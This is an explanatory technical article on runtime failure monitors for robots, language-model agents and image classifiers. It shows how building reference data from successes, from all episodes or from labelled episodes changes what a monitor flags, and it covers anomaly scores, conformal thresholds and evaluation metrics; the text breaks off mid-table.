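# How the choice of reference data shapes what a runtime monitor flags

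## Runtime monitors and the data they treat as normal

A runtime monitor is a program that scores another system's behaviour as it runs and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers use monitors on robots, cars and software agents (programs in which a language model calls tools to carry out a task). Many monitors learn what counts as normal from recorded behaviour, known as reference data. This data is divided into episodes, each of which records one attempt at a task from start to end. The recorded steps of an episode are its trajectory.

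The builder of a monitor chooses which episodes to include in its reference data, and the same behaviour can raise an alarm under one choice and pass under another. A success-only reference contains only episodes that achieved the task. An all-episodes reference contains every recorded episode, regardless of outcome. A labelled reference contains both successes and failures, each marked as such.

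In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to clean up spills with a towel. The human demonstrations it learned from contained only white and grey towels. When they gave it a green one, it usually failed but sometimes cleaned up the spill. We can compare three hypothetical monitors by having each score one of the robot's successful episodes with the green towel.

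The first monitor has a success-only reference made from the white and grey towels. Nothing in that reference looks like a green towel, so the score goes up and the monitor probably raises an alarm. The towel is unusual, but there is no need to stop the robot.

The second monitor's reference data includes all episodes, successful or not, from a period when green towels were common. The episode resembles many of these, so the monitor raises no alarm. It would also raise no alarm if the robot failed with the green towel in its usual way, because the reference data contains many such failures.

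The third monitor uses labelled reference data, and its response is harder to predict. If it learned to detect something that affects the outcome, such as a poor grip on the cloth, it stays silent. But if nearly every green-towel episode in the records failed, it may have learned to detect the colour instead, in which case it raises a false alarm even though its reference data is labelled.

### The parts of a monitor

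A runtime monitor that is separate from the model it monitors can observe the model's inputs, its internal representation or its outputs. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) groups such monitors this way. For a robot arm, the inputs are camera images and joint readings, and the outputs are the movements chosen by its policy (the trained controller). The internal representation consists of activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output.

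*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what language agents' logs can hold, including prompts and responses, tool arguments and results, timestamps and token counts. Operators cannot always get all of this. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a monitor that uses only tool calls, because prompts and internal reasoning may be confidential. The choice of signals matters because no reference data will help a monitor detect a failure that leaves no trace in them.

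The monitor then turns its observations into an anomaly score, a number that rises as behaviour departs from the reference data. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give a simple example for agents that serve airline and retail customers. They record the agent's activations h at each step, a list of d numbers. From successful runs they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number. The score of a new step is

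z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d

which is roughly how many standard deviations the step lies from the average successful step. The score of the whole run is the score of its most unusual step. The reference data enter this formula only through μ and σ. Compute those two from different episodes and the arithmetic stays the same, but z now measures distance from something else.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets its threshold using the highest score from each held-out episode, so that nine in ten of those scores fall below it. This is a simple form of conformal threshold.

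A single fixed threshold may not suit every stage of a task. Park, Erickson and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Execution Monitoring for Anomaly Detection During Robot Manipulation*, recorded force and sound while a robot pushed a microwave door shut. In a normal run, the force climbs, the latch springs, and there is a loud click. These changes make the run fit the model better at some points than at others, so the researchers varied the threshold with the robot's progress.

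When the score crosses the threshold, the monitor raises its alarm. The robot might then stop, switch to a safe fallback or ask a person for help.

### What each kind of reference data costs

Building a reference only from successful runs requires checking each run's outcome. This was easy to automate for the customer-service agents because Naagarajan and Streif looked at the final state of the database, not at what the agent told the customer. The difficulty was getting enough successful runs, since only 64 of 660 succeeded.

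Outcome checks can also be wrong. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) describes how a robot's own success detector can pass an episode in which the robot did not accomplish the task, and the episode then enters the data as a positive example. Unnoticed failures in reference data that is supposed to contain only successes are called contamination.

An all-episodes reference uses the whole log without labels, so it takes by far the least work to build. However, the log may contain an unknown and possibly large proportion of failures. If Naagarajan and Streif had used all 660 runs, nine-tenths of their reference would have been failures. In most of those failures the agent stopped before the task was done, so the monitor would have treated stopping early as normal.

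A labelled reference needs failures as well as successes. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that provoking failures puts the robot and its surroundings at risk, and that the range of possible failures is too wide to cover. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier project that collected about 2,000 trajectories, roughly two hours of robot time, to train a failure classifier. Two hours is not much for one task, but it becomes a burden if every new task needs the same again, and the classifier may still miss kinds of failure that did not occur during collection.

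When real failures are scarce, researchers can create them artificially. *TrajAD* (2026) perturbs correct trajectories of language agents and completes each run from that point. This method is safe and can produce as many examples as needed, but a monitor trained on them may learn to detect traces of how the failures were made. For this reason, *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* disturbs a simulated robot until it actually misses, rather than taking the cruder shortcut of editing the labels.

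"Success" data can mean human demonstrations, in which a person performs the task or steers the robot through it, or the robot's own successful episodes. A robot that has learned from people may still move more slowly or less smoothly than they do, so its ordinary clumsiness counts as a departure when the reference data are human demonstrations, but not when they are its own successful episodes.

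Some monitors use both human demonstrations and the robot's own successful runs. Xu and colleagues learn the score from the demonstrations and set the threshold from the successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) similarly learns scores from expert demonstrations and sets thresholds from 19 successful robot runs per task. Römer and colleagues use the robot's own successful runs for both steps, with 50 per task in simulation and 10 on real robots.

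### Novelty and failure

Behaviour is novel if it differs from the reference data, whether or not it does harm. Papers also call such behaviour anomalous or out-of-distribution, and Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the last term as an umbrella for the others. An episode is a failure if it did not achieve the task, whether or not the behaviour was novel. A monitor that responds to novelty alone therefore handles two of the four possible combinations correctly, because it flags novel failures and does not flag familiar successes.

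| | Task succeeds | Task fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar behaviour | No alarm, correct | No alarm, failure missed (familiar failure) |
| Novel behaviour or circumstances | False alarm (harmless novelty) | Alarm, correct |

The successful green-towel episode is new but harmless when the reference contains only white and grey towels. A failure can also look familiar, as when a service agent politely hands the customer over to a human colleague without finishing the job. Naagarajan and Streif note that successful runs can end with the same hand-off. Robots can fail in a similar way. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) separates erratic failures, where the planned actions change abruptly over time, from cases where the policy consistently takes actions that do not solve the task. For the consistent failures, it uses a second detector, a model that interprets images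 and assesses progress.

The frequency of the two awkward combinations depends on the reference data, because an episode is novel only relative to a reference. A failure that recurs every day is novel relative to a success-only reference, provided it looks different from success in the observed signals, but it is familiar relative to a reference that includes all episodes. Researchers often use the experimental design to decide what counts as novel instead. Römer and colleagues counted an episode as novel if they had altered the scene, for example by changing the size of the blocks that the robot had to stack. This keeps the label independent of any monitor's score, although a changed block may make little difference to the robot.

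### Measuring how well a monitor works

Suppose a monitor scores ten episodes. The four failures score 10, 9, 7 and 3, and the six successes score 8, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 5.5, the monitor raises five alarms, three on failures and two on successes.

- The detection rate is the share of failures that raise an alarm: 3 out of 4, or 75%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of successes that raise an alarm: 2 out of 6, or 33%.
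- Precision is the share of alarms that fall on failures: 3 out of 5, or 60%.
- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. There are 24 such pairs and the failure scores higher in 19 of them, which gives 0.79. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

AUROC is convenient for comparing scores because it does not depend on the threshold, but it can be misleading because it also does not depend on how rare failures are. If the monitor scores the same four failures but 600 successes instead of six, with the same false alarm rate, it raises 200 false alarms and still only three correct ones. Precision drops below 2%, while the detection rate and AUROC do not change. Naagarajan and Streif ran into this problem and recommend using their monitor to rank runs for human review.

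A monitor may also reach a respectable AUROC by tracking something trivial, such as run length. In one dataset, failed runs tended to be longer, and counting the steps in a run gave an AUROC of 0.716. A monitor has to beat that figure on the same data before its score is evidence that its reference data helped.

Early alarms make detections harder to count. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), between 29% and 38% of one monitor's alarms came before the simulator's marker for the start of the failure. Such an alarm might be an early warning, or a false alarm in an episode that happened to fail later. The surgical robot study counts a failure as detected only if the score is above the threshold at or after the marked start, and reports earlier alarms separately. Studies that count alarms raised at any time will tend to show higher detection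 rates.

### Where the idea came from

Learning from normal examples alone predates the robots described above. Tax (2001), in *One-class classification*, traces that term to a 1993 paper by Moya and colleagues. The task is to draw a boundary around examples of one class, the target, and reject whatever falls outside. Tax gives machine monitoring as a use, since measurements of a machine in good order are easy to collect, but a full set of faulty ones would require breaking the machine in every possible way.

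Tax also described the main limitation of using only target examples. A designer can estimate how many normal cases the boundary will wrongly reject, but not how many abnormal cases it will wrongly accept. The designer of a monitor can therefore estimate its false alarm rate from successes alone, but needs failures, if only for testing, to estimate its detection rate.

In *Support Vector Data Description*, Tax and Duin (2004) developed a method that fits a spherical boundary around the target data. The method tolerates some outliers in the training set, and when negative examples such as labelled failures are available, it can use them to tighten the boundary.

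In robotics, Park and colleagues trained their 2016 monitor on non-anomalous runs and defined an anomaly as a significant difference from past signals associated with task success. They describe an earlier example of each main approach. A robot that flipped a box with chopsticks predicted failure by comparing its signals with those from successful trials, and another monitor learned from both positive and negative examples.

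A follow-up the next year shows how easily novelty can be confused with failure. In *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017) monitored a robot that fed yogurt to volunteers. They staged twelve types of anomaly to test the monitor, which reached an AUROC of 0.871. Some of the anomalies, such as a frozen system or a spoon that missed the mouth, would spoil the feeding, but others, such as background noise or a sound from the user, might not. The AUROC treats every anomalous run as a positive case, whether or not the feeding failed, so it does not measure how well the monitor predicted whether the volunteer got the yogurt.

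## What each choice of reference data makes the score measure

Anomaly scores use many different formulas, but most rise as a behaviour becomes rarer in the reference data. Statisticians measure how common a behaviour is by its density. If behaviour falls into a few distinct types, the density of a type is its share of the episodes. If behaviour varies continuously, like the path of an arm, density is the share per unit of whatever the monitor measures. For example, Naagarajan and Streif computed a score z for customer-service agents. If the activations follow independent bell curves, the steps with the highest z have the lowest density.

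Four quantities are enough to compare the three kinds of reference data. For a behaviour x, let s(x) be its density among successes and f(x) its density among failures. Let p be the failure rate. The density of x among all episodes is then a weighted average:

m(x) = (1 − p) s(x) + p f(x)

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the three monitors would rank behaviour as follows.

- A success-only monitor gives the highest scores where s is lowest.
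- An all-episodes monitor gives the highest scores where m is lowest.
- A labelled monitor gives the highest scores where pf/m is highest. This is the probability that an episode showing x is a failure, because pf is the part of m that comes from failures.

Only the labelled monitor measures failure. The success-only score does not depend on f. The all-episodes score depends on f in the wrong direction, because the more common a behaviour is among failures, the larger m becomes and the lower the score.

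### A worked example

A hypothetical robot puts mugs on a shelf. Its log holds 1,000 episodes, of which 200 failed, so the failure rate p is 0.2. Its behaviour falls into four types. In type A, the robot grips the handle and sets the mug down normally, but 40 of these mugs later tip over. In type B, it takes a detour around an obstacle and always succeeds. In type C, it grips the rim and the mug usually slips. In type D, the arm freezes halfway.

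| Behaviour | Successes | Failures | s | m | Failure probability pf/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary placement | 770 | 40 | 0.9625 | 0.81 | 4.9% |
| B: detour | 20 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0% |
| C: grip on the rim | 10 | 150 | 0.0125 | 0.16 | 93.8% |
| D: frozen arm | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 100% |

Suppose each monitor flags its two highest-scoring types. The success-only and labelled monitors both flag D and C, which catches 160 of the 200 failures and raises 10 false alarms. The all-episodes monitor flags D and B, which catches 10 failures and raises 20 false alarms. It doesn't flag C, the slipping mugs, because they make up 16% of the log, eight times the share of detours (B).

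This difference barely affects AUROC. With ties counted as half, AUROC is 0.89 for the success-only monitor and 0.87 for the all-episodes monitor. The gap is small because the two rankings differ only in the order of B and C, and B contains just 20 of the 800 successes. The choice of reference matters a great deal when each monitor flags two types, but not when each flags three, because both would then flag the same three.

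All three monitors miss the 40 failures in A. These episodes look like A's 770 successes in every signal the monitors receive, so catching them would mean stopping the successes too. The monitors differ in what they would flag third. The success-only monitor would flag B, which would add 20 false alarms and catch no more failures. The labelled monitor would flag A, which would catch the 40 failures but add 770 false alarms.

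A labelled reference is unreliable when the robot does something that appears nowhere in the records, a weakness the table doesn't show. In that case s and m are both zero, so the two monitors that look for rarity raise an alarm. But the failure probability is zero divided by zero, and a real classifier will output whatever its fitted formula gives that far from the data. Success-only monitors therefore have an advantage against kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.

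### When failures are rare

Subtracting s from m gives

m − s = p(f − s)

As failures become rarer, an all-episodes reference resembles a success-only reference more closely, because the gap between the two densities shrinks in proportion to the failure rate. How rare failures must be depends on how similar they are to one another. If the mug robot's failure rate p drops while s and f stay the same, C becomes rarer than B in the log only once p is below 1/61, about 1.6%. At a failure rate of 5%, the all-episodes monitor would still flag detours before slipping mugs.

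The failure rate has to fall so far because three-quarters of the failures take the same form. If the 160 episodes in C had been split into 16 distinguishable forms of ten episodes each, every form would have been rarer than B, and the all-episodes monitor would have flagged those episodes first even at a failure rate of 20%.

The same formula applies to contamination, with p now the share of unnoticed failures in the success-only reference. If 14 of the 200 failures are included with the 800 successes, in their usual proportions, ten or eleven of them belong to C. That raises C's count from 10 to 20 or 21, equal to B's or just above it, so a contamination rate below 2% is enough to undo the ranking.

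### Learning from successes and unlabelled episodes

An engineer often has a small set of confirmed successes and a large log that nobody has checked. Together they can replace a labelled reference, at least in principle. Rearranging the formula for m gives

s/m = (1 − pf/m) / (1 − p)

Since p is the same for every episode, s/m falls whenever the failure probability rises. Ranking episodes from lowest to highest s/m therefore gives the same order as the labelled monitor, but computing s/m requires no labelled failures. For the mug robot, s/m is 0 for D, 0.08 for C, 1.19 for A and 1.25 for B.

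Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) turned this relationship into a general method in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*. The builder treats the confirmed successes as one class and the unchecked log as the other, then trains a classifier to tell them apart while capping the share of successes it may flag. They proved that the best classifier for this task is also the best at separating successes from failures under the same cap. The builder does not need to know the failure rate or what failures look like, as long as the log contains some.

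The method magnifies the classifier's errors. In the bound that Blanchard and colleagues derived, the classifier's shortfall on the substitute task can be multiplied by 1/p when it is converted to missed failures, where p is the fraction of episodes that fail. This factor is 5 when a fifth of episodes fail and 100 when one in a hundred does.

Their experiments on 18 standard classification datasets show this drawback. They used one class as the normal examples and hid the other in an unlabelled set. When half of the unlabelled examples were novel, the new method had a higher AUROC than a low-density detector on 14 datasets. On one with 60 features, the new method scored 0.935 and the low-density detector scored 0.415, which is worse than chance. When a tenth were novel, the new method had the higher AUROC on only seven datasets, and on one about thyroid disease it scored 0.786 against the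 low-density detector's 0.985. At that proportion, some of the smaller datasets had fewer than ten novel examples to learn from.

Blanchard and colleagues also tested a compromise by adding artificial points, spread evenly over the possible values, to the unlabelled set. If the log contains few real failures, the artificial points dominate and the classifier flags whatever is rare among successes. Versions of this compromise had the best average rank when a tenth or a fifth of the unlabelled examples were novel. In a runtime monitor, the artificial points would also give the classifier examples in regions that the records do not cover, so it could learn to flag behaviour that nobody has seen before.

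Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, studied a slightly different arrangement, in which someone labels a random selection of the positive examples, here the successes, within a single dataset. Suppose an engineer confirms 80 of the mug robot's 800 successes at random and leaves the other 920 episodes unlabelled. On average, 77 of the 810 episodes in A are labelled, 2 of the 20 in B, 1 of the 160 in C and none in D. A classifier trained to predict which episodes are labelled would give these types probabilities of 9.5%, 10%, 0.6% and 0%. Each is one-tenth of the true probability of success, so the classifier ranks the types correctly.

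This works only if every success has the same chance of being in the labelled set. If the engineer confirms only the episodes that look most ordinary, no detour receives a label, and the classifier ranks detours no safer than frozen arms. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* calls this kind of bias particularly challenging. Existing methods must either estimate each positive example's chance of receiving a label or rely on restrictive assumptions about how examples were labelled. Human demonstrations raise the same problem, because a classifier can separate people's successes from a robot's logged episodes by the robot's clumsier motion alone.

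Comparing the two sets of data also gives a lower limit on the failure rate. For the mug robot, B's share of the log is 0.8 times its share of successes, which is possible only if at least 20% of all episodes failed. This limit equals the true rate because B never fails. If every type of behaviour failed sometimes, the limit would fall below the true rate. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no useful upper limit exists in general when behaviour varies continuously, because failures can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from successes. A builder can therefore use this comparison to show that an unchecked log contains failures, but not that it contains only a few.

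### When rarity among successes is the best test

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, a monitor catches the most failures for a given false alarm rate if it flags the behaviours with the highest ratio f/s. These are the behaviours most over-represented among failures. For the mug robot, the ratio is infinite for D, 60 for C, 0.21 for A and zero for B.

The failure probability pf/m increases with f/s, which is why a perfect labelled monitor is the best possible one. The ranking does not depend on p, so it stays the same when engineers collect failures deliberately and train on equal numbers of successes and failures. The probabilities do change, and A's failure probability would be 17% instead of 4.9%. Anyone reading the score as a probability has to correct it for the real failure rate.

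Low s gives the same ranking as f/s if f is constant, meaning that failures are spread evenly over the behaviours that also occur among successes. Blanchard and colleagues point out that most work on novelty detection makes this assumption without stating it. The rankings also match under the weaker condition that f/s falls whenever s rises. The mug robot violates even this condition, because detours are rarer than ordinary placements among successes but never fail. The success-only monitor still does well because the violation affects only the order of A and B, which both fall below its threshold.

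Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, made the hidden assumption explicit. They compared the data with a second distribution, μ, from which a builder can generate artificial anomalies. Let h be the density of the data relative to μ, and let ρ be the threshold below which the monitor raises an alarm. If artificial anomalies outweigh real examples by ρ to 1, the probability that a given point is a real example is

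h / (h + ρ)

This exceeds one half exactly when h is above ρ. Flagging low-density points is therefore the same as training the best possible classifier to separate real data from artificial anomalies. By choosing μ, the builder of a success-only monitor makes an assumption about what failures look like. Many popular density methods use an even spread by default.

The same framework links the monitors. If the data are successes and μ is an even spread, it gives the success-only monitor. If μ is the unchecked log instead, h becomes s/m, which ranks episodes by their failure probability. Steinwart and colleagues designed their method to handle this case too, where the builder can sample from μ but has no formula for it.

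An even spread is a reasonable guess when failures are varied and nobody knows what form they will take, but a poor one when most failures follow one pattern, especially if that pattern is close to normal behaviour.

### Rarity depends on how behaviour is described

Suppose a robot arm moves a mug one metre, and its successful runs take between 1 and 10 seconds, with every duration equally common. A monitor that scores runs by how rare their duration is gives them all the same score. If it uses average speed instead, the same runs range from 0.1 to 1 metre per second, and more than half of them, those lasting over 5 seconds, fall between 0.1 and 0.2. The density of runs is 100 times higher at the slowest speed than at the fastest, so the fast runs get the highest scores. Duration and average speed contain the same information here, since either can be calculated from the other.

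*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that even a perfect density model can rank points in any order, depending on how the data are recorded. For any continuous distribution with a positive density everywhere, and almost any choice of score for each point, there is a reversible transformation of the data under which every point's density equals its chosen score.

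An image of 15,625 pixels shows how the points with the lowest density can differ from those a person would call anomalies. Nearly all the pixels are close to black, and about one in a thousand is white. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the white pixels are almost identical in colour, while the black ones are spread over a range of shades with a thousand times the volume, so the two groups have the same density. The lowest density belongs to a particular dark grey, which is hard to see among the black.

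Ratios do not have this problem, because re-expressing the data multiplies s, f and m at each point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. So in the ideal case, the labelled monitor and the s/m monitor each give the same ranking whether they record duration or speed. With limited data, the choice of signals still affects how easily a classifier can learn the ratio.

The problem remains when a monitor sorts behaviour into types. If the mug robot's monitor divided ordinary placements into 77 slightly different kinds, each with ten successes, every kind would be as rare among successes as gripping the rim. Yet the failure probability of each kind would stay near 5% if the failures divided in the same way. Le Lan and Dinh note that similar choices arise with text, such as how to split it into tokens, the units a language model reads.

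A success-only monitor can still work well, but its performance depends partly on which signals it uses, and builders cannot justify that choice from the reference data. They can instead use what they know about the task to choose signals in which rare values indicate risk. Römer and colleagues, for example, look for novelty in the policy's own representation of camera images, reasoning that novelty there is more indicative of failure than novelty in the raw images.

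### Setting the threshold from successes

A score only ranks behaviour, so the builder also has to choose a threshold. A conformal threshold does this by counting. The builder sets aside some successful episodes that played no part in training the score and records the highest score in each one. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* gives the formula. With N calibration episodes and a permitted false alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position

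⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

when the scores run from lowest to highest. The brackets mean rounding up. With 19 successes and α at 5%, this gives 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores.

If a new successful episode is of the same kind as the 19 calibration successes, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak score. The monitor raises a false alarm only if the new episode has the highest, and the chance of that is 1 in 20. Because the calculation uses peak scores, it covers false alarms at any moment in the episode. With fewer than 19 calibration episodes, the rank given by the formula is past the end of the list of scores, so no finite threshold can guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

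The guarantee formally requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 20 scores is equally likely. A robot's successes with a green towel do not meet this condition if all calibration episodes used white or grey towels. The guarantee therefore does not cover harmless novelty, such as a new towel colour, which is where a success-only monitor is most likely to raise false alarms.

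The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over many possible calibration sets. A single set of 19 may contain no high-scoring successes, which leaves the threshold too low. If all 19 scores fall below the 90th percentile for successes, the true false alarm rate exceeds 10%. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, if the episodes are independent. More calibration episodes make it less likely.

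Unnoticed failures in the calibration data raise the threshold instead. If one of the 19 supposed successes is a failure with a very high score, that score becomes the threshold, and the monitor will miss every failure that scores lower. If 5% of supposed successes are failures, the chance that at least one of 19 calibration episodes is a failure is 62%.

### What the threshold does not guarantee

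The counting argument works for any score, including a useless one. If a monitor assigned random numbers to episodes, a conformal threshold would still hold its false alarm rate to 5%, but the monitor would detect only about 5% of failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the monitor's ability to recognise successes, and that a similar result for failures would have required failure data.

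*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) proves the same kind of bound for a monitor that tracks how much a robot's planned actions change from one moment to the next. The paper suggests that any warning is likely to indicate a failure because false alarms are rare. That holds only where failures are common enough, since the share of warnings that are correct drops as failures become rarer.

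If the builder calibrates the threshold on all episodes, the permitted rate α limits all alarms, including correct ones. Suppose α is 5% and 20% of episodes fail. Out of every 1,000 episodes, about 200 fail, but the monitor can flag only about 50. Even if every alarm is correct, it catches a quarter of the failures on average. In general, if a fraction p of episodes fail, the average detection rate cannot exceed α/p, however good the score is. To catch most failures this way, the builder has to permit an alarm rate at least close to the failure rate, which requires a rough idea of the failure rate.

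To limit missed failures, the builder has to calibrate on failures. Given 19 recorded failures, the builder sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores, and the monitor raises an alarm for anything that reaches it. The monitor misses a new failure of the same kind only if that failure has the lowest score of the 20, and the chance of that is again 1 in 20.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, developed this approach for systems that warn drivers of danger or predict that a robot will fail to grasp an object. To keep the miss rate below ε, their method needs roughly 1/ε unsafe examples. They recommend slightly more in practice, about 30 for a miss rate of 5%, so that the threshold is not overly conservative. On recorded driving data, the miss rate stayed below ε, and the rate of unnecessary warnings was below 1% in many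 tests.

They also showed what happens with too few examples. For a warning system that uses only the order of the scores, a guaranteed miss rate of ε from T unsafe examples requires a false alarm rate of at least

1 − (1 + T)ε

in the worst case. With nine examples and a 5% limit on misses, that is 50%. With none, it is 95%, so the system would have to raise an alarm almost all the time.

Thirty examples is a small number for a safety guarantee. A standard statistical method can need about 600 unsafe examples to verify a miss rate of 5% with 95% confidence. The conformal method needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. It applies to each dangerous situation separately and allows misses to occur together. Luo and colleagues argue that this is good enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, where many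 warnings could fail at once.

A team can calibrate the threshold on failures that were not used to train the score. For example, it could train the score on successes alone and then use 30 recorded failures to set the threshold. The guarantee would cover only the kinds of failure in that sample, just as a threshold set from successes covers only successes like those used to set it.

Calibration also cannot make up for a score that does not separate failures from successes. To hold the mug robot's miss rate to 5%, a monitor must catch 190 of its 200 failures. Flagging C and D catches 160, so the other 30 must come from the 40 failures among the ordinary placements in A. Because the score does not separate those failures from A's successes, the monitor has to flag three-quarters of the placements in A at random. It would then raise false alarms on about 73% of all successes.

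## Image classifiers: leaving misclassified examples out of the reference

An image classifier is the simplest case for comparing reference data because each image is a complete episode, in which the network predicts a class and is either right or wrong. Training images are already labeled, so sorting them into successes and failures takes almost no work.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) fitted the same monitor twice, once on all training images (an all-episodes reference) and once on only those the network classified correctly (a success-only reference). The comparison is several years old and used small images, but only the reference data changed between the two versions.

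### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Guérin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of input a monitor could flag. An input is out-of-distribution if it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-model-scope if the network gets it wrong. The model's scope is the set of inputs x for which the network's prediction f(x) equals the true answer Ω(x), and an ideal monitor rejects everything else. Retraining the network changes its scope but not which inputs are out-of-distribution.

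The edge of the training distribution is hard to locate. One of the researchers' networks, a ResNet, correctly classified 93.7% of test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Accuracy fell to 80.4% when they brightened the images by a factor of two, 55.2% at a factor of three and 37.9% at a factor of four. No brightness level is an obvious place to start calling the images out-of-distribution, but anyone with the labels can check whether a prediction was wrong.

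### What a perfect novelty detector misses

To see how much the two targets differ, the researchers took three image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each with nine sets of out-of-distribution images. Three sets showed classes the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are images altered almost imperceptibly to cause errors. Testing two networks on each of the 27 resulting datasets gave 54 scenarios.

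They then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Since they knew which set each image came from, they could have it reject every out-of-distribution image and accept every ordinary test image. They measured the share of the network's errors it caught, which they call recall, another name for the detection rate.

In the scenarios with new classes, median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the monitor missed more than 7% of the errors. The missed errors were ordinary test images that the network had misclassified.

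The size of the gap depends on the network's accuracy and on the mix of images. Suppose a test contains 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 from new classes. A network with 93% accuracy on the ordinary images gets 700 of them wrong, so the perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,700 errors, or 93%. At 73% accuracy, which *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) reports for both networks on CIFAR-100, it catches 79%. If only one image in a hundred came from a new class, the same detector would catch about 13% of the more accurate network's errors. Tests with many unfamiliar images therefore make novelty detection look more useful for safety than it would be where such images are rare.

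Recall was even lower for altered images and attacks, and the detector also rejected many correct predictions. It cannot make that mistake with new classes, because every prediction is wrong. But the ResNet still classified 55.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at the brightness used in the experiments, so more than half of the detector's alarms on that set were false. The brightened images that the network classified correctly are a case of harmless novelty.

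### The best monitor depends on the target

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios. Four used the network's outputs, such as the probability it gave to its chosen class. The other two used activations from the last layer before classification. One of these, Outside-the-Box (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019), checks whether activations fall within ranges recorded during training. It clearly had the highest recall for the network's errors, but not for out-of-distribution images. A developer who chose a monitor by how well it detects out-of-distribution images could therefore reject the one that catches the most errors.

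*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found an even wider gap in a larger comparison of 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, each trained differently on the large ImageNet collection. The GRAM detector, which uses statistics from many layers, had an AUROC of about 0.90 when separating out-of-distribution images from ordinary ones, but only 0.50, which is chance, when separating wrong predictions from right ones among ordinary images. The probability of the chosen class, a much simpler score, reached 0.85 on the second task.

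Krumpl and colleagues count GRAM's result as a strength because a novelty detector should accept a familiar image even if the network misclassifies it. But the same result is a serious weakness in a monitor meant to stop errors.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built on a classifier do not reliably measure novelty either. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on distance from the training activations had an AUROC of 0.537, because training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Every dog was also misclassified, so the detector did badly at flagging both novelty and errors. Different reference images would not have solved this, since the dogs' activations overlapped with those of cats.

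Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch. They also recommend testing monitors on each kind of unfamiliar input, because a monitor may catch errors on one kind of input and miss them on another.

### How Outside-the-Box uses its reference

To build the monitor, Henzinger and colleagues run the trained network on the reference images and record the activations in a layer near the output. For each class, they store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor rejects the prediction if any neuron is outside its range in the predicted class's box. Optionally, they first group similar images and give each group its own smaller box.

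The edges of a box depend only on the most extreme values, so a single unusual image can move them a long way, even though it would hardly change an average over thousands of images. In a small example from the paper, five images of one class produce values from 0 to 0.04 on one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on another. If a sixth image of that class, which the network misclassified, produces 0.30 and 0.45, including it makes the box more than 11 times as large, and nearly all of the added area is empty.

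Henzinger and colleagues already left misclassified images out of the reference. They note in a footnote that this is not crucial for detecting novelty, but that in their experiments it reduced the number of wrong predictions the monitor accepted.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an earlier monitor that also left misclassified training images out of its reference. For each correctly classified training image, the monitor stored a pattern recording only whether each neuron was on or off. It raises an alarm when a new pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class by more than a set number of neurons.

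The monitor was tested on a network that misread 1.19% of handwritten digits. When the monitor required an exact match with the reference, it flagged 7.66% of the images, and 10.7% of those were real errors. When it allowed two neurons to differ, it flagged 0.6%, and 31.7% of those were real errors. The share of alarms that were real errors tripled, but these figures imply that the share of errors caught fell from about 69% to 16%.

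Guérin and colleagues credit both papers with the idea that leaving out misclassified images would help a monitor catch more errors, and their contribution was to measure the effect.

### Changing only the reference data

This experiment used the Outside-the-Box monitor with one box per class. The monitor needs no threshold, so differences in how thresholds were set could not affect the result.

| Reference images | Mean recall | Mean precision |
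|---|---|---|
| All training images | 0.75 | 0.68 |
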